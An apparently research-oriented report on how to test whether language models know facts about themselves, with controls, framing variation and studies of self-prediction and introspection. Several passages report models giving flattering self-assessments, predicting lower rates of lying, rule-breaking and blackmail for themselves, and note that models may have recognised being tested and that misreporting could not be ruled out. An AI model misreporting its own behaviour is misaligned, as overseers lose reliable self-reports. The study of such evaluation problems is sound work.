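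Putting the fact in the prompt also brings it to the model's attention. So even after a good result on this control, the original failure could mean that the model doesn't know its maker, or that it knows but didn't retrieve the name while explaining how to boil an egg. Suppose that a model that doesn't know its maker would fail 95% of the trials where French is correct, and that a model given the fact in the prompt fails 5%. If a model that knows its maker always retrieved the name, one failure would raise the probability of ignorance from 50% to 95%. If it retrieved the name only 70% of the time and otherwise did no better than an ignorant model, it would fail 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 32% of trials, and one failure would raise the probability to only 75%.

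### Ask for the fact

The tester should ask "Which company made you?" in a new conversation, because an answer given just before the task would become part of the prompt and supply the fact.

If the model names company X, it can at least state the fact, but it failed to retrieve or apply it during the task. The tester can then ask the question first and give the task in the same conversation. If the model passes, it probably had trouble with retrieval.

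If the model names another company, Y, the tester should run the task again with company Y in the rule. A model that now replies in French is following the rule correctly but has a false belief about its maker. It does lack self-knowledge, and a clearer prompt wouldn't help.

If a model says it doesn't know which company developed it, it may be ignorant or repeating a trained denial. The tester can require it to choose from a list of companies, in a different order each time. A correct choice is convincing only if models from other companies don't also choose that company, since they may all be guessing the most famous developer.

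### Vary the framing

How many framings of a task to try depends on what share of reasonable framings would reveal a model's self-knowledge. If 30% would, and the tester picks framings independently, five framings would all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten would all miss it 3% of the time. Five to ten framings is a sensible start, and a high-stakes conclusion calls for more.

The framings also have to differ in how they present the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) used five prompts for each problem, an original and four variants with changes such as new names or reordered clauses. These changes can reveal a score that depended on lucky wording. But if a model treats the French-or-English rule as background text, renaming the companies probably won't help. A better set would present the rule as a direct instruction, a game, a setting in a configuration file and a line of code, each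 with and without a reasoning trace.

The benchmark kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. That is reasonable for a test meant to find weak spots, but a tester who chose framings this way would favor ones that hide a model's self-knowledge.

Trying many framings creates the opposite risk, that one of them will appear to work by chance. Suppose a tester tries 24 prompts on a model with no self-knowledge, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one spurious success is:

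1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The tests usually overlap, which lowers this figure, but it can remain large. If the model picks a language at random and the tester runs 100 trials of each prompt, the best of the 24 prompts will score about 60% on average, although the model's true rate is 50%.

A tester can correct for trying many prompts by choosing the best one on one set of items and scoring it on another. The tester might use 50 everyday questions to choose the framing, then 50 new ones to measure the pass rate. This returns the chance of a false positive to 5%, however many prompts the tester tried on the first set.

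*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed with evaluation conditions, especially when researchers ran few trials. It recommends ranking prompts by the low end of their likely score range, so that a prompt with a high but uncertain average doesn't automatically rank first.

Testing on new questions doesn't remove every problem when the task depends on a single fact. One of the 24 prompts might happen to associate company X's name with French, and it would then produce the right answer on both sets of questions. Giving the winning prompt to a model from another company would reveal this, as it would when checking worked examples for leaks.

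Worked examples or fine-tuning, with the maker's name left out, are worth trying only after these steps. A reliable pass then suggests that the model already knew its maker. If the model learns to apply the rule to other facts about itself but still fails on its maker, ignorance becomes the better explanation.

### A null result that survived the checks

Blandfort and Pawar applied many checks of this kind to a different ability, models' prediction of their own behavior. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the larger models both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Nine evaluations measured behavior such as demographic bias, factual accuracy, lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and blackmail.

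In one evaluation, a model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects, and the user then insisted that another option was right. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. Separately, they described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it abandoned correct answers more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which counted as a correlation of zero.

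The table gives the average correlations across the evaluations and entries.

| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
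| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Not applicable | +0.53 |

A model's predictions fitted other models' behavior (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). The predictions therefore contained information about how AI assistants behave, but very little specific to the model making them.

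Noisy measurements could have produced low correlations even if the models knew themselves well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the random error in the measured rates. They excluded cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. With the exact items, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of its ceiling. Unstable answers didn't cause the low correlations either, since when the researchers split repeated predictions into two halves, the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95.

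A model might also have had little to know about itself in particular. On factual accuracy, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, because they mostly found the same subjects hard. Failing to predict that 4% is weak evidence of missing self-knowledge. The demographic-bias evaluation is a better test, because about three quarters of the variation was model-specific and the models saw everything that defined each case. Even there, asking about "you" worked no better than asking about AI agents in general (+0.26 each).

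Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one set of cases and scored them once on another. To test whether better choices would have changed the result, they picked the best setting for each small model and evaluation in hindsight. This raised the correlation for plain self-report by an average of only 0.07. But the plain question had just two settings, with and without a request for honesty, so a very different framing might still raise the correlation more.

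The researchers tested several framings separately. In one, a model reported only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, so it never had to admit to a particular one. Comparing lists with and without the sensitive behavior gave predictions with a correlation of 0.00. Slang, together with a remark that models do this all the time, raised the correlation to about +0.47 for one model on one evaluation. The improvement held up when the researchers repeated the test, but the same wording produced flat denials or noise in other models. A framing can therefore help one model without revealing an ability that models share.

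Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Because of this flattering bias, a model's assurance that it wouldn't do something is poor evidence about its behavior.

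Fine-tuning had mixed results. The researchers trained four models on records of how often they agreed with various statements and how much their answers depended on whether agreeing meant saying "yes" or "no". Llama 3.3 70B's predictions of this dependence improved from a correlation of 0.46 to 0.93, but the training also changed the dependence itself by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B. A tester who trains a model to predict which problems it can solve therefore has to measure its ability again after training.

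On demographic bias, all four models described themselves better after this training, partly because their behavior had become more typical of AI models. Adjusting for that left gains of 0.07 to 0.29. This shows that the plain question could detect some self-knowledge when a model had it, which makes the original failures more informative. But the models didn't consistently improve on other evaluations.

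### How far the null result reaches

The agentic evaluations are the weakest part of the evidence. Models saw only the start of a long interaction, so they may have failed because they couldn't foresee how it would develop. Some larger models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. These models may have recognized they were being tested, and the researchers had no way to check.

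The comparison between small and large models is also imprecise. On four evaluations, the larger models' self-reports were better by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar specified thirteen outcomes before scoring the final set; nine held, one held in part and three didn't.

Some evidence points to a small self-specific signal. After the researchers accounted for other models' average behavior, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behavior. A general skill at reading the items could also produce this correlation. The researchers also could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

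The study tests what models say about their own habits, so its result may not apply to the French-or-English task. Developers often train a model on its name and maker but have little reason to train it on how often it gives in to a user in each of 57 subjects. The study's controls are easier to reuse, because a tester can check the reliability of the scores, compare the model with others, and use separate items to choose prompts for any fact a model might know about itself.

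Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a similar result for grammar and word prediction. For grammar, they gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one feature. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and also used eight prompts to ask it which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random start.

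The models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no further advantage when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. Misunderstanding the prompts can't fully explain this, because the models were good at picking the grammatical sentence. Their accuracy plays the same role as a pass on the supplied-fact control.

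The comparison has limited power. If two models have nearly the same preferences, a model can gain little by consulting its own, just as models' shared difficulties left little to predict about factual accuracy. The result is good evidence against a large advantage from self-access in these models, but weaker evidence against a small one. It also concerns preferences between sentences, which developers don't normally train a model to report.

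### Crediting self-knowledge that isn't there

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with self-knowledge when it is responding to something in the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers matched models' apparent knowledge of their own states. They also reexamined the experiments in which models detect an injected concept. Those experiments compared trials with an injection to ordinary trials, so a model could do well by noticing that something was unusual, without recognizing an intervention in its internal activity.

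Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but nobody changed the model's activity directly. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting nothing, they seldom reported an injection on ordinary trials and fairly often reported one on injected trials. But they also frequently reported one on the "obsessed" trials.

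That result alone could be a fault of the answer options, since "nothing" was hardly right either. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen strongly preferred "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection, not that the models lack it. Their standard is also stricter than this report's standard for self-knowledge. A model that can tell that its own state is unusual has some usable information about itself, even if it can't identify the cause.

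A similar control for the French-or-English task would add a misleading cue about the model's maker. The tester could mention company Y's products several times before the rule, without saying who made the model. If the model then replies in French when the rule names company Y, its earlier successes with company X may also have depended on cues in the prompt. Or the new cues may have overridden the model's knowledge of its maker, so the tester should repeat the task with all such mentions removed.

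### Choose wording that fits the evidence

The table gives wordings for a model that keeps failing the original task. Each wording also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except that the last two do not require the evidence in the third row, which describes a model that answers the direct question correctly.

| Conclusion | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model failed under this prompt." | The tester has read the replies and counted refusals and format errors separately. |
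| "The model did not use the fact in this task." | The model passes when the prompt supplies the fact. |
| "The model can state the fact but did not use it in this task." | The model passes the supplied-fact control and answers the direct question correctly. |
| "We found no sign that the model has the fact." | The model fails the direct question and a varied set of framings, with the best framing scored on new items. |
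| "The model probably lacks the fact." | Examples or training that leave out the fact don't help, and models known to have the equivalent fact about themselves pass the same tests. |

The last requirement lets the tester estimate how sensitive the test is. If a model from company Y reliably names its maker but also fails the French-or-English task, company X's model may be failing for the same reason, and "probably lacks" would be too strong. If company X's model has a stable false belief about its maker, the tester can say more specifically, "The model believes that company Y made it."

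These conclusions apply to one version of a model under particular settings. Many papers omit those details or generalize beyond them. *Frontier Lag* used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and estimated that 52.5% of their abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category. It had the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of those that tested models capable of reasoning, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on, while 2.2% of abstracts did. An evaluation date appeared in 18.4% of the full texts. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their main model.

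The papers with available full texts aren't a random sample. When details are missing, readers can't tell whether a failure came from a model without a reasoning trace, which can matter a great deal for self-fact tasks, although the omission doesn't make the result wrong. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist and treats three items as essential: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to assess, and whether reasoning was on. The checklist also includes the evaluation date, tools, prompting strategy, sampling settings and number of runs.

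A report on missing self-knowledge should also give the full prompts, the number of framings tried, how the researchers chose among them, and the results for those that didn't work. It needs separate counts of refusals and format errors, the scores on the supplied-fact control and the direct question, and a description of any training. For the invented model at the start, a fair summary after the first two steps would be: "With reasoning off and one framing, the model chose French in 12 of 80 answered trials that named its maker and 11 of 80 that didn't. When the prompt stated who made the model, it passed 95% of the trials where French was correct. We have not yet tested whether it can name its maker when asked."
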